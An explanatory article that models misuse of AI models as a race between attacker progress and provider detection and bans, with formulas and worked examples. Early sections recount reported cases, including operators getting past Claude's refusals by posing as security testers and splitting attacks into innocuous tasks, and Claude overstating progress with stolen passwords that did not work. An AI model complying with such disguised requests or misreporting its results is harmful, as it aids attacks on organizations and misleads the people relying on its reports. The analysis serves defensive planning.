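# Race models of AI misuse: attacker progress against detection and account bans

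## The attacker, the detector and the ban

A race model of AI misuse is a probability model of two simultaneous processes. A person uses an AI model to work toward a harmful goal, while the company that provides it tries to notice that person and close the account. Nobody knows in advance how long either will take, so the race model treats both times as random. It computes how often the attacker finishes first, or how much harm the attacker does before the ban. Engineers and operations researchers have long used such models to plan how to protect nuclear sites and disrupt terror plots. AI providers have a similar problem because part of their enforcement happens after the AI model has answered.

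### One campaign on a timeline

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers, a group that Anthropic judges to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used the company's programming agent, Claude Code.

The campaign began with requests that Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators got past this by posing as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked harmless on its own. In one sequence Anthropic describes, going from scanning a target to gaining a foothold inside its network took one to four hours of Claude's work and two to ten minutes of a human's. Extracting and sorting a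 database took another two to six hours. Claude sometimes overstated its progress by reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

The sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. They confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. There is also evidence that the group handed its access to other teams, who could continue inside the victims' networks without Claude.

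So for a few victims, the attacker had what was needed before the bans came. For the others, the published account does not show whether the bans stopped the attack or it would have failed anyway. The account also gives no date for the first harmful request, so outsiders cannot tell whether detection took days or months.

Four quantities describe any such episode:

| Quantity | Meaning | In the espionage campaign |
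|---|---|---|
| Completion time, C | Time the attacker needs to reach the harmful goal if nobody intervenes | Hours for each of the stages that Anthropic timed |
| Detection time, D | Time from the start of misuse until the provider has a usable alarm about that attacker | Not public |
| Enforcement delay, m | Time from a usable alarm to a ban that takes effect | Up to about ten days, shorter for some accounts |
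| Ban time, B = D + m | Time from the start of misuse to the ban | Not public |

The attacker wins the race if C is no longer than B. The probability of that event is the completion probability.

### Why a ban needs an argument about time

Some safeguards act before an answer reaches the user. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. When these safeguards work, the attacker gets no help from the model, so there is no race between the attacker's progress and detection. A ban acts later, on an account that may already have received a good deal of help, and the attacker keeps that help after the ban.

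Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline and does not depend on Claude. The ban surely set the cell back, but how far depends on what it still needed from Claude at that point.

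Timing matters just as much within a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a password-theft scheme carried out by an AI agent. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the victims' passwords, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that first flags the conversation at message 71 correctly identifies it as harmful, but too late to prevent any of these steps. Most evaluations of monitors would still give it full credit because they score only whether a flag appears, not when.

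The same gap can occur in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers start with a broad claim and break it into smaller claims that someone can test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. A supporting claim is that the developer will correct the deployment within one month of seeing risk rise toward that threshold.

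Clymer and colleagues argue that whether a month is too long to repair safeguards for all users depends on the attacker. They consider a universal jailbreak, a reusable way of wording requests that makes a model answer nearly any harmful question as if it had no safeguards. If such a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a month would be too slow, but if a novice still needed months of work, the developer would have time to react. They leave the fast threats as an open question. Closing one account is a smaller job than repairing safeguards for everyone, but any enforcement delay should likewise be judged against the time the attacker needs.

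A provider whose safety case relies on bans therefore has to show roughly that, in at least, say, 95 percent of serious attempts, the ban takes effect before the attacker has what they need. Even a large count of banned accounts does not show this, because it includes accounts closed too late. A high detection rate does not show it either, unless the detections are dated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the aim of combining safeguard tests as learning how much the safeguards slow bad actors down. For bans, the delay has to be long enough for the ban to take effect first, and judging that requires a model of how long the attacker and the ban each take.

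### The tools from probability

A probability distribution gives the possible values of a random quantity and how likely each one is. For example, the distribution of completion time for a task might be 8 days for half of all attackers and 12 days for the other half. Its expected value is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, which here is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 days.

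The average time attackers need does not by itself determine how many finish before they are banned. If the ban always comes on day 9, an attacker who needs exactly 10 days never finishes. Attackers in the mixed group also need 10 days on average, but half of them finish before the ban.

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that an event has not happened by time t. The name comes from medical statistics, where the event is usually death. For completion in the mixed group, S(9) is 0.5 because half of the attackers are still at work on day 9. For detection, S(t) is the share of attackers who have not set off a usable alarm by time t.

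The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. With a detection hazard of 0.2 per day, an attacker who is undetected at the start of an hour has about a 0.8 percent chance (0.2 ÷ 24) of being detected during that hour. Over a full day the chance is 18 percent rather than 20, because the hazard applies only to attackers who remain undetected, and their number shrinks during the day.

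Hazard and survival carry the same information. If h(u) is the hazard at time u, then

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

The probability S(t) that an attacker is still undetected at time t is e (about 2.718) raised to minus the total hazard accumulated by then. When the hazard is a constant λ, that total is λt, so S(t) = e^(−λt). Detection times then follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/λ. For λ = 0.2 per day, the average detection time is 5 days, at which point e^(−1), or 37 percent, of attackers are still undetected. Half of all alarms come within about 3.5 days, but a minority of very late ones raises the average.

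Constant hazard is a convenient but strong assumption. It implies that an attacker who has stayed hidden for a month can expect another 5 days before discovery, the same as one who started this morning. The espionage campaign fits this poorly. Anthropic attributes the alarm to the sustained nature of the attack, which suggests that the hazard grew as activity accumulated.

The difference can matter a lot. A second detector might have a hazard of 0.1 per day for the first five days and 0.3 per day for the next five. By day 10 its hazard adds up to 2, the same as with a constant 0.2, so 13.5 percent of attackers remain undetected under either detector. On day 5, however, 61 percent remain undetected under the rising hazard and 37 percent under the constant one. A provider that compared the detectors only on day 10 would think them equally good, but an attacker who needed five days to finish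 would strongly prefer the second.

The last tool is independence. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their probabilities. Suppose half of all attackers would finish within 10 days, and 13.5 percent stay undetected for 10 days. Under independence, 6.8 percent do both. But if all the attackers who stay undetected would also finish in time, the figure is 13.5 percent, and if none of them would, it is zero.

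It is not obvious whether faster attackers are detected sooner or later in AI misuse. Skill probably helps an attacker both to work quickly and to stay hidden. But speed also creates traffic that a provider can see. At its peak, the espionage campaign sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Splitting work across many sessions, as the Yemen cell did, hides its purpose but may well slow the attacker down.

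### A running example

An attacker needs C = 10 days of work to reach a harmful goal. The time D until the provider's detection produces a usable alarm is exponential with a constant hazard of λ = 0.2 per day, so it averages 5 days. Review and enforcement then take exactly m = 2 days.

The average ban time is 5 + 2 = 7 days, three days less than the attacker needs, and the provider wins most of the time. But detection time varies a great deal around its average, so the risk depends on how many attackers stay hidden long enough to use up the three-day margin.

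All three inputs are illustrative, and none comes from a provider's records. Real cases fall well above and well below them. Among the biological cases that Anthropic reported in 2026, one researcher worked with Claude on avian influenza for several weeks and exchanged thousands of messages. A customer of an unauthorized reseller had Claude draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic does not assert that either intended harm, but the range of working times is still informative. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, so the attacker in the running example is rather quick by that standard.

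Measuring time in days does not affect the result. Ten hours of work against a hazard of 0.2 per hour and a two-hour delay would give the same completion probability, because only the proportions between the three inputs matter. Fixing the work at 10 days and the delay at 2 days is a simplification, and so is the constant hazard. A constant hazard implies that every attacker would trigger an alarm eventually, but some may work in ways that a given monitor would never flag.

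### Where the approach comes from

Protecting nuclear sites raised the same problem half a century ago. *Safeguards Methodology Development History*, by Chapman, Bennett and colleagues, dates the first models at Sandia Laboratories, a US government laboratory, to 1974. These early models simulated attacks one scenario at a time and were slow to run, so Sandia developed analytic methods that calculate a result directly. EASI is an analytic method for estimating the chance that guards interrupt an intruder. Its premise, as Sasser (1978) states in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, is that guards can stop a determined intruder only if they learn of the intrusion while enough of the intruder's task remains. In counterterrorism, Kaplan (2010), in *Terror Queues*, presented the first models specifically of how undercover agents detect and interrupt ongoing plots.

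In computer security, work on the subject began with diagrams such as the threat logic tree, introduced in 1991, which breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that lead to it. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a survey by Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), counts more than 30 related methods, some of which represent the timing and order of steps as well as the defender's countermeasures.

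Researchers on AI misuse have so far published parts of a race model. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) covers the attacker's side. It treats testing an AI agent as a search for the first successful jailbreak and computes the probability of finding one within a limited number of strategies and conversation turns. The tester sets those limits beforehand, but a real attacker does not know when the ban will come. Pramod and colleagues provide a way to score the timing of detection in messages rather than days. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a model that estimates yearly risk from safeguard tests. In that model, a ban delays the attacker but does not end the attempt.

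*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on computer security from Bud Ecosystem, models the race using three times: the time to harm, the time to usable detection, and the delay until a countermeasure works. Prevention requires the detection time plus the countermeasure delay to be shorter than the time to harm. The paper does not cover AI accounts or bans, and its worked example, which runs in seconds, uses assumed rates.

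## The probability that the attacker finishes before the ban

The attacker wins if C ≤ D + m. If all three were fixed numbers, this comparison would determine the outcome in every case. Schwartau informally introduced a similar idea in computer security, "time-based security", in 1999. Farhang and Grossklags (2017) develop it into a game between an attacker and a defender in *When to Invest in Security?*. Their model's protection time (how long the attacker needs to succeed), detection time, and reaction time (how long the defender needs to restore a safe state) correspond closely to C, D and m.

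In practice, attackers differ and alarms come at random, so the attacker finishes before the ban (C ≤ D + m) in only some attempts. It is easiest to calculate the completion probability for a single attacker first.

### From one attacker to many

The attacker in the running example needs exactly 10 days to finish. The ban comes 2 days after the alarm, so the attacker succeeds if there is no alarm in the first 8 days. With a detection hazard of 0.2 per day, the probability of this is e^(−0.2 × 8) = 0.202. If the ban came at the moment of the alarm, the attacker would have to avoid detection for all 10 days, and the probability would be e^(−0.2 × 10) = 0.135. The 2-day review therefore makes this attacker about 1.5 times as likely to finish.

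The same reasoning works for any length of job. Write S_B(t) for the probability that the ban has not come by day t. With a constant detection hazard λ and a fixed delay m,

S_B(t) = 1 if t ≤ m, and S_B(t) = e^(−λ(t − m)) if t > m.

An attacker who can finish within the delay always wins, however good the detector is, because no ban can happen before the delay ends.

Suppose that half of all attackers need 5 days to finish and half need 15. The five-day attackers must avoid detection for 3 days, which has probability 0.549, and the fifteen-day attackers must avoid it for 13 days, which has probability 0.074. The completion probability across both groups is the average, 0.312.

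For a general mix of attackers, one does the same thing with more groups:

P(C ≤ B) = E[S_B(C)] = ∫₀^∞ f_C(t) S_B(t) dt.

Here E stands for the average over attackers, and f_C(t) dt is the share of them whose work would take between t and t + dt days. The integral multiplies each group's share by its chance of still having an account on day t and adds up the results. This is the core formula of a race model. It requires the time the work would take and the time until the ban to be independent, an assumption discussed below.

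The formula is not specific to security. In *First Passage Under Restart*, Pal and Reuveni (2016) use the same integral for any process that may either finish or be interrupted and sent back to the start, such as a search party that bad weather forces back to base. They mainly study what happens after the restart, which for AI misuse would mean an attacker opening a new account. The chance of finishing before the first interruption is one part of their calculation.

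One can also calculate the probability of prevention, which is the probability that the attacker's work is unfinished at the time of the ban. If S_C(t) is the probability that the work is unfinished on day t, the probability of prevention is the average of S_C(D + m) over all detection times D. It equals one minus the completion probability, so one can calculate whichever is easier.

### Two exponential clocks and a fixed delay

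In the best-known special case, the attacker's hazard of finishing the work is also constant. This hazard is called the completion rate, μ. If the work takes 10 days on average, μ = 0.1 per day.

The attacker finishes at rate μ and the alarm goes off at rate λ, as long as neither has happened yet. The alarm comes first with probability λ/(λ + μ), its share of the combined rate. With λ = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, this probability is two thirds.

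An alarm alone does not stop anyone, so the attacker must also fail to finish during the m days that follow. A constant hazard has no memory, so the chance of another m days without completion is e^(−μm), just as it would be for an attacker who started at the moment of the alarm. For a 2-day delay it is e^(−0.2) = 0.819. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

P(prevention) = [λ/(λ + μ)] × e^(−μm).

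The same formula can be derived from the provider's side by integrating the product of two terms over all t: the density of an alarm on day t, λe^(−λt), and the probability that the attacker is still at work m days later, e^(−μ(t + m)). In the running example with exponential work, the probability of prevention is 0.667 × 0.819 = 0.546, so the probability of completion is 0.454.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, the September 2026 paper discussed in the previous section, gives this formula and works through an example. Harm occurs at a rate of 0.02 per second (after 50 seconds on average) and detection at 0.10 per second (after 10 seconds on average). The probability of prevention is 0.833 with no delay and 0.457 with a 30-second delay. With the delay, the attacker wins more often than not, even though the defender needs 40 seconds on average and the attacker needs 50.

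The paper also considers the limit in which detection is instant. The first factor then goes to 1, and prevention approaches e^(−μm), which is 0.549 in the example. A perfect detector would therefore raise prevention from 0.457 to 0.549, a gain of only nine percentage points. By the same formula, keeping the original detector and halving the delay to 15 seconds would raise prevention to 0.617. A provider in that position should spend any additional money on reviewers first, at least if halving the delay costs no more than a perfect detector would.

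Farhang and Grossklags open with a real case close to this limit. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome hijacked the plane and told ground control, so detection was about as quick as it can be. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without an escort because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

The formula can also include a deadline. For T ≥ m, the probability that the provider prevents the harm and has the ban in place by day T is the prevention probability multiplied by 1 − e^(−(λ + μ)(T − m)). For the running example with exponential work and T = 7, this is 0.424. By then, 39 percent of attackers have finished and 18 percent are still at work with open accounts. Anyone scoring the provider after a week would have to decide how to count the attackers still at work.

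Staff at the AI company Bud Ecosystem wrote the paper. The company began in 2023 as a research lab for AI and open-source models, according to Electronics For You's *Bud Ecosystem Builds GenAI Platform That Runs LLMs Without GPUs*. Their affiliation matters little here because the mathematics is standard, as they acknowledge, and a reader can check it in a few lines. They assume that the countermeasure always works once it is in place, which for a ban means that the attacker does not come back.

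The constant completion hazard is the weak assumption. It may be reasonable for an attacker who tries jailbreaks until one works, since any attempt could succeed, but it poorly describes an attacker who has to build something in parts. After nine days of a ten-day job, that attacker is nearly done, but an exponential model with a ten-day mean would still predict another ten days on average.

### Why the average working time is not enough

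We can see how much this choice matters by holding the average working time at 10 days and the detection rate at 0.2 per day, and changing only how much the working time varies.

At one extreme, the rate of discovery is constant. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) considers an attacker who must break through n defenses in a row, each taking time τ. The attacker covers their tracks, so the defender can discover them only at the defense they are currently attacking, at a rate λ. The probability of getting through every defense undiscovered is e^(−λτn). If λ is 0.2 per day, ten defenses of one day each give e^(−2) = 0.135, the same as for ten days of uninterrupted work. In this formula, discovery ends the attack immediately, so the delay between discovery and the ban has to be added separately.

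Between fixed and exponential work lies a job with several stages of uncertain length. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, model an intruder who moves through a computer network step by step while the defender is away. The defender returns at random, at a constant rate. Each step is then a small race of its own between two exponential clocks. If the intruder completes steps at rate κ and the defender returns at rate λ, the intruder completes one step in time with probability κ/(κ + λ). Because neither clock has a memory, the next step is a fresh race with the same odds. The probability of completing at least n steps is therefore

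[κ/(κ + λ)]ⁿ.

In their simulations, the intruder makes two moves for every visit by the defender, so it completes a two-step route with probability 0.444 and a five-step route with probability 0.132. The running example has ten stages that last an average of one day each. The attacker gets through each stage with probability 1/1.2, or five in six, and through all ten with probability 0.162.

When the work almost never takes less than 2 days, the 2-day delay before the ban multiplies the completion probability by e^(0.2 × 2), or 1.49, because an attacker detected in the last two days of work still finishes. This raises the probability from 0.135 to 0.202 for fixed work and from 0.162 to 0.241 for ten stages. For exponential work, the same multiplication would give 0.497 instead of the correct 0.454 found above. About 18 percent of those attackers finish within the first two days and are certain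 to succeed, but the multiplication would give them a probability above 1.

| Working time, 10 days on average | Completion probability, no delay | With a 2-day delay | With a 2-day delay and instant detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.333 | 0.454 | 0.181 |
| Ten equal exponential stages | 0.162 | 0.241 | Below 0.0001 |
| Fixed | 0.135 | 0.202 | 0 |

With the delay included, assuming exponentially distributed work gives more than twice the risk that assuming fixed work does, even when the average is the same.

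The results in the last column differ even more. If the working time is fixed or has many stages, better detection can reduce the risk to almost zero. If it is exponential, 18 percent of attackers finish before any ban could reach them. If the provider wants to stop 95 percent of attempts, the example level from the previous section, and cannot shorten its 2-day delay, it needs a detection rate of about 0.37 per day (an alarm after 2.7 days on average) for fixed working times and about 0.49 per day for ten stages, but no detection rate is high enough for exponential working times.

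Lohn points out that improving the detection rate λ, the time per defense τ or the number of defenses n reduces risk exponentially, because all three are in the exponent of e^(−λτn). This is true when the working time is fixed. Doubling the detection rate from 0.2 to 0.4 per day, with no delay, then cuts the completion probability from 0.135 to 0.018. When the working time is exponentially distributed, the same improvement cuts it only from 0.333 to 0.2.

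### Why variable working time favors the attacker here

For the same mean time, variation in how long attackers need raises their average probability of success, because the curve e^(−λt) falls steeply at first and then flattens out. With λ = 0.2 per day and no delay, an attacker who needs exactly 10 days succeeds with probability 0.135. In a group where half need 5 days and half need 15, the faster half succeed with probability 0.368, a gain of 0.233 over the ten-day attacker, and the slower half succeed with probability 0.050, a loss of 0.086. The group averages 0.209. The loss is smaller than the gain because an attacker who needs 10 days is already likely to be banned before finishing.

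A curve of this shape is convex, so the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average input (Jensen's inequality). By Pal and Reuveni's formula, when interruptions come at a constant rate r, the chance that a process with duration T finishes first is the average of e^(−rT). Spreading out T while keeping its mean therefore never lowers the chance that the process finishes first.

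With a fixed delay, S_B(t) stays at 1 until day m and then falls, so variation in working time can hurt the attacker when the average is near m. If the delay is 2 days, an attacker who needs exactly 2 days always finishes before the ban. If half of such attackers needed 1 day and half needed 3, some of the second group would be banned first, and the overall completion probability would drop to 0.909. With the running example's detector and delay, this exception disappears once the average working time exceeds about six days. At an average of 10 days, a fixed working time gives a completion probability of 0.202, the lowest of any distribution with that average and therefore the best case for the provider.

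The completion probability has no comparable upper limit below 1. Suppose 90 percent of attackers need 1 day and 10 percent need 91 days. The average is again 10 days, but the faster group finishes within the delay, so the completion probability is 0.9. With an average of 10 days, the probability can therefore be anywhere from about 20 percent to almost 100 percent. A study that reports only the average time a harmful task takes omits much of the information needed for a race model. If it could report only one figure, the share of people who finish quickly would be more useful.

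Rules that compare average times have the same defect. Lohn derives one for a defender who, unlike the one here, can also discover an intruder from the defenses already broken. It calls for more defenses than the time to discover and expel an attacker divided by the time to break one defense. In the running example, where the ban takes 7 days on average, the rule would require more than seven one-day defenses, so ten would be enough. Yet an attacker who leaves no such traces gets through ten before the ban one time in five. Lohn flags this problem and gives the exponential formula for attackers who cover their tracks.

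The effect of variation in the detection time depends on the attacker. If every alarm came on exactly day 5, every ban would come on day 7, and an attacker with 10 days of fixed work would never succeed. With random alarms of the same average, 20 percent of these attackers would finish. Variation has the opposite effect when work times are exponential. In that case, 50 percent of attackers would finish if every ban came on exactly day 7, but only 45 percent would if alarms were random. Many of these attackers finish early, so an unusually early ban stops more of them than an unusually late one lets through.

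Real detection times can vary widely. Farhang and Grossklags examined a public database of security incidents and found 150 hacking and malware cases with an exact time to discovery. The times ranged from 10 hours to 6 years and averaged 198 days, but defenders discovered 72 percent of the cases sooner than the average. They discovered about 23 percent within 20 days, whereas under an exponential distribution with the same average the share would be less than 10 percent. A model that used that distribution would therefore overestimate the chance that an intruder who needed 20 days could finish before being detected.

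These cases cannot be used to estimate the probability that an attacker finishes before being stopped, because the database collects publicly disclosed breaches and mostly omits attacks that defenders stopped in time. Only five cases gave an exact time for the data theft. Four of those also gave an exact discovery time, and in all four the data was stolen before anyone noticed, as one would expect in a sample of mostly successful attacks.

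### What independence assumes

All of these figures are calculated assuming that completion time and ban time are independent. This requires, for instance, that attackers with 5 days of work face the same daily detection hazard as those with 15.

That assumption is natural for a guard who makes rounds at random. In Kouam and Rass's model, which is close to this case, the intruder may know where the defender has placed sensors and choose a route accordingly, but the defender visits at the same rate whatever the intruder does. An AI provider's alarms, however, respond to what the attacker sends.

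When independence fails, the core formula needs one change. The chance of still having an account on day t must be the chance for those attackers who need t days, not for attackers in general:

P(C ≤ B) = ∫₀^∞ f_C(t) P(B ≥ t | C = t) dt.

The vertical bar means "given that". Under independence, the conditional probability reduces to S_B(t). *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* makes the equivalent correction from the defender's side. It conditions the probability of future harm on the detection time and the delay.

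Suppose the five-day and fifteen-day attackers send the same requests and differ only in pace. If each request carries the same small risk of an alarm, the fast group's daily hazard is three times the slow group's. At 0.4 per day for the fast group and 0.133 for the slow group, both accumulate a total hazard of 2 over the job. With no delay, both groups succeed with probability 0.135, so variation in working time no longer raises the average. With the 2-day delay, the fast group succeeds with probability 0.301 and the slow group with 0.177, because two days without enforcement cover a larger part of a short job. The average is then 0.239, compared with 0.312 when both groups face a hazard of 0.2 per day.

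For a monitor that reacts to volume, a calculation that assumes the attacker's speed and the time until the ban are independent can overstate the risk from fast attackers. It can also understate that risk if the skill that makes some attackers fast also makes them harder to detect.

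## Expected harm when harm builds up until the ban

The completion probability treats every attempt as a success or a failure. In a ten-day job, a ban on day 9 counts as a complete win for the provider and a ban on day 11 as a complete loss. This measure works for an attacker who wants one finished product. But a fraud operation takes money from victims every day until someone stops it, so the relevant measure is how much harm it has done by the time of the ban.

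Let the harm function H(t) be the total harm an attacker has done if the ban comes on day t. The ban time B is random, so the expected harm is the average of H(B). If harm starts from zero and builds up gradually, this average is also

E[H(B)] = ∫₀^∞ H′(t) S_B(t) dt,

where H′(t) is the harm per day on day t. Each day's harm counts in proportion to S_B(t), the chance that the ban has not come by then.

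Few security models include a function for how harm builds up until the ban. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* has a formula for expected loss, but it assigns each scenario a single fixed loss, so the loss is the same whether the ban comes a day or a year too late. Steady, threshold and exponential harm are three simple alternatives. They are illustrative, and real misuse will often mix them.

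### Steady harm

A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as people looking for a match. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages from Claude, or about 170,000 a day, in conversations with at least 25,000 people. Messaging used up a quota that users paid to refill, so the number of messages is a rough measure of the harm.

If harm builds up at a constant rate r per day, then H(t) = rt and the expected harm is r × E[B], which depends only on the average ban time. With the running example's average of 7 days, such an operation would send about 1.2 million messages before the ban. Shortening detection by a day reduces expected harm by the same amount as shortening review by a day.

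Multiplying the average harm rate by the average ban time gives the expected harm only if the two are unrelated. Suppose half of all operations send 300,000 messages a day and half send 40,000, for an average of 170,000. If the provider bans the large ones after 4 days and the small ones after 10, the average ban time is 7 days. The product of the averages is 1.19 million messages, but the average operation sends only 800,000. If the large operations are better hidden and the ban times are swapped, the average rises to 1.58 million. A provider that wants to summarize steady harm in one number should therefore weight each ban time by the operation's daily message volume.

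### Threshold harm

Instructions for a weapon are closer to the opposite extreme, where there is no harm until the attacker has the complete set, and then the full harm, h. The expected harm is h times the completion probability, P(C ≤ B), or 0.202h in the running example.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a formula of the same form for AI misuse. For each way of attacking, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the average harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. Clymer and colleagues also multiply by the damage per successful attempt in their model of yearly risk. A race model can supply only part of the success probability, because an attacker with complete instructions may still fail to carry them out.

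Threshold harm depends on the ban time only through the chance that the ban comes after completion. Suppose a better detector raises an immediate alarm on everyone the provider would otherwise have banned within 10 days, so that their bans now come on day 2. The average ban time drops from 7 days to 4.6, and a steady fraud does about a third less harm. The threshold harm does not change, because the same attackers still last beyond day 10.

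The sharp threshold is a simplification. Half a set of instructions may be useful to someone who can find the other half elsewhere, so harm may rise in several smaller steps.

### Exponentially growing harm

In some attacks, one success makes others possible, because a stolen login may give access to another system. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, who broke into a software company and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours.

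The simplest model of such an attack is H(t) = e^(gt), with harm measured in multiples of its level at the start. If g is 0.1 per day, harm doubles about every 7 days. With a constant detection hazard λ and a fixed delay m, the average harm at the time of the ban is

E[e^(gB)] = e^(gm) × λ/(λ − g), provided that g < λ.

The first factor is the growth during the review, which happens no matter when the alarm comes. The second comes from averaging over detection times. Harm per attacker grows at rate g while the share of undetected attackers shrinks at rate λ, so their product shrinks at rate λ − g. Integrating λe^(−(λ − g)t) over all t gives λ/(λ − g).

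For the running example with g = 0.1, the average harm is 1.22 × 2 = 2.44, while an attacker banned on day 7 would have reached only 2.01. The gap widens quickly as g approaches the detection rate of 0.2. At g = 0.19, the average is 29, but harm on day 7 is only 3.8.

At g = 0.2, the average harm is infinite. Every 3.5 days, harm doubles and the number of undetected attackers halves, so each 3.5-day period adds the same amount to the average, and these periods continue indefinitely.

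*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes a mechanism that Reed and Hughes proposed to explain the sizes of cities and incomes. If something grows exponentially and stops at an exponentially distributed time, its final size follows a power law. Here, harm grows at rate g and bans occur at rate λ, so the chance that harm exceeds a large value x falls in proportion to x^(−λ/g). The mean is infinite when g is at least λ. The average over any actual set of cases is still finite, but it jumps whenever a rare, enormous case occurs, so last year's average is a poor guide to next year's.

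Statisticians have also worked out how growing losses should change when to raise an alarm. Shiryaev's classic 1963 version of the problem balances false alarms against a penalty proportional to the delay in detection. *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay* (Poor, 1998) replaces this with a penalty that grows exponentially, and *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay* (Beibel, 2000) solves a continuous-time version. With the proportional penalty, the best rule is to raise the alarm once the odds that the trouble has started reach a set level. With the exponential penalty, the rule also weights each possible starting date by how much the penalty would have grown since then. For AI accounts, this would mean acting on weaker suspicion if the misuse may already have been going on for a month.

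Beibel also shows that the exponential penalty turns into the proportional one as growth becomes slow. At 1 percent growth per day, the attacker in the running example adds an average of 7.4 percent to the initial harm by the time of the ban. A steady-harm calculation gives a close approximation of 7 percent.

### When harm has a ceiling

No real attack does infinite harm. A fraud runs out of victims, and an intruder runs out of connected networks. Suppose that harm grows exponentially until it reaches a ceiling and then stays there. For the running example's ban times, the results are:

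| Growth rate per day | Median harm | Average, no ceiling | Average, ceiling of 1,000 | Average, ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | Infinite | 11.2 | 21.5 |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | Infinite | 41 | 444 |

When the growth rate is well below the detection rate, the ceiling on harm hardly affects the average because almost no attackers get near it. At a growth rate of 0.3, the ceiling largely determines the average. Raising it from a thousand to a million makes the average about 11 times larger but does not change the median attacker's harm. With a ceiling of a thousand, the 1.5 percent of attackers who reach it account for 36 percent of all harm.

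The infinite average is best read as a warning that expected harm depends on how much there is to damage and on the few attackers who stay hidden longest. A provider would have to estimate both, but it will have very few cases of attackers who lasted for weeks.

The infinite expected harm also depends on the detection hazard staying constant while the attack grows. If each additional unit of harm has the same small chance p of setting off an alarm, the harm added before the alarm averages 1/p, however fast the attack grows. Faster growth brings the alarm sooner, but it also increases the harm done during the review that follows. Over a two-day review, total harm rises by a factor of 1.8 at a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and by a factor of 7.4 at 1 per day.

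### What the average time to ban leaves out

A provider might report that it bans abusers after 7 days on average. The table compares three patterns of ban times that all have this average, and the last row shows the improved detector described above. Steady harm is measured in days' worth of damage, threshold harm is the share of the full harm from a ten-day job, and growing harm uses g = 0.1 without a ceiling.

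| Ban times | Steady harm | Threshold harm | Growing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always day 7 | 7 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Running example | 7 | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| 90% on day 2, 10% on day 52 | 7 | 0.10 | 19.2 |
| Running example with early alarms made immediate | 4.6 | 0.20 | 2.1 |

The average time to a ban is enough to calculate expected harm when harm builds at a steady rate. For threshold or growing harm, it isn't enough even to rank detectors. A provider that usually bans on day 2 but sometimes takes 52 days does better than the running example against threshold harm, but about eight times worse against growing harm. Comparing detectors in these cases requires knowing the share of attackers still active at several dates, including late ones.

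The average can also mislead when most of the harm comes early. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) studied Facebook around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and found that 90 percent of engagement with a post came within 30 hours. When Facebook began removing older posts nearly a week after the attack, the removals disrupted less than 1 percent of the engagement those posts were still predicted to receive.

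*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) models how much harm a post does before its removal. A post's half-life is the time it takes to generate half of its direct reactions, and the paper cites half-lives of 24 minutes on Twitter, 24 hours on LinkedIn and 8.8 days on YouTube. If reactions faded exponentially and removals followed the running example's ban times, removal would prevent about 6 percent of the direct reactions on LinkedIn and 61 percent on YouTube. Schneider and Rizoiu use a slower-fading curve and also count reactions to reactions. They estimate that removal within 24 hours would typically reduce harm by 29 percent for the more viral of two Twitter topics and by 13 percent for the other. The reduction is larger for the more viral topic because preventing one repost also prevents all the reactions that would have followed from it.

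### Harm that outlasts the ban

All of these calculations count harm only until the ban. This is reasonable for the dating apps' AI personas, which needed Claude to write each message, but not when the attacker has used the model to build something that works without it.

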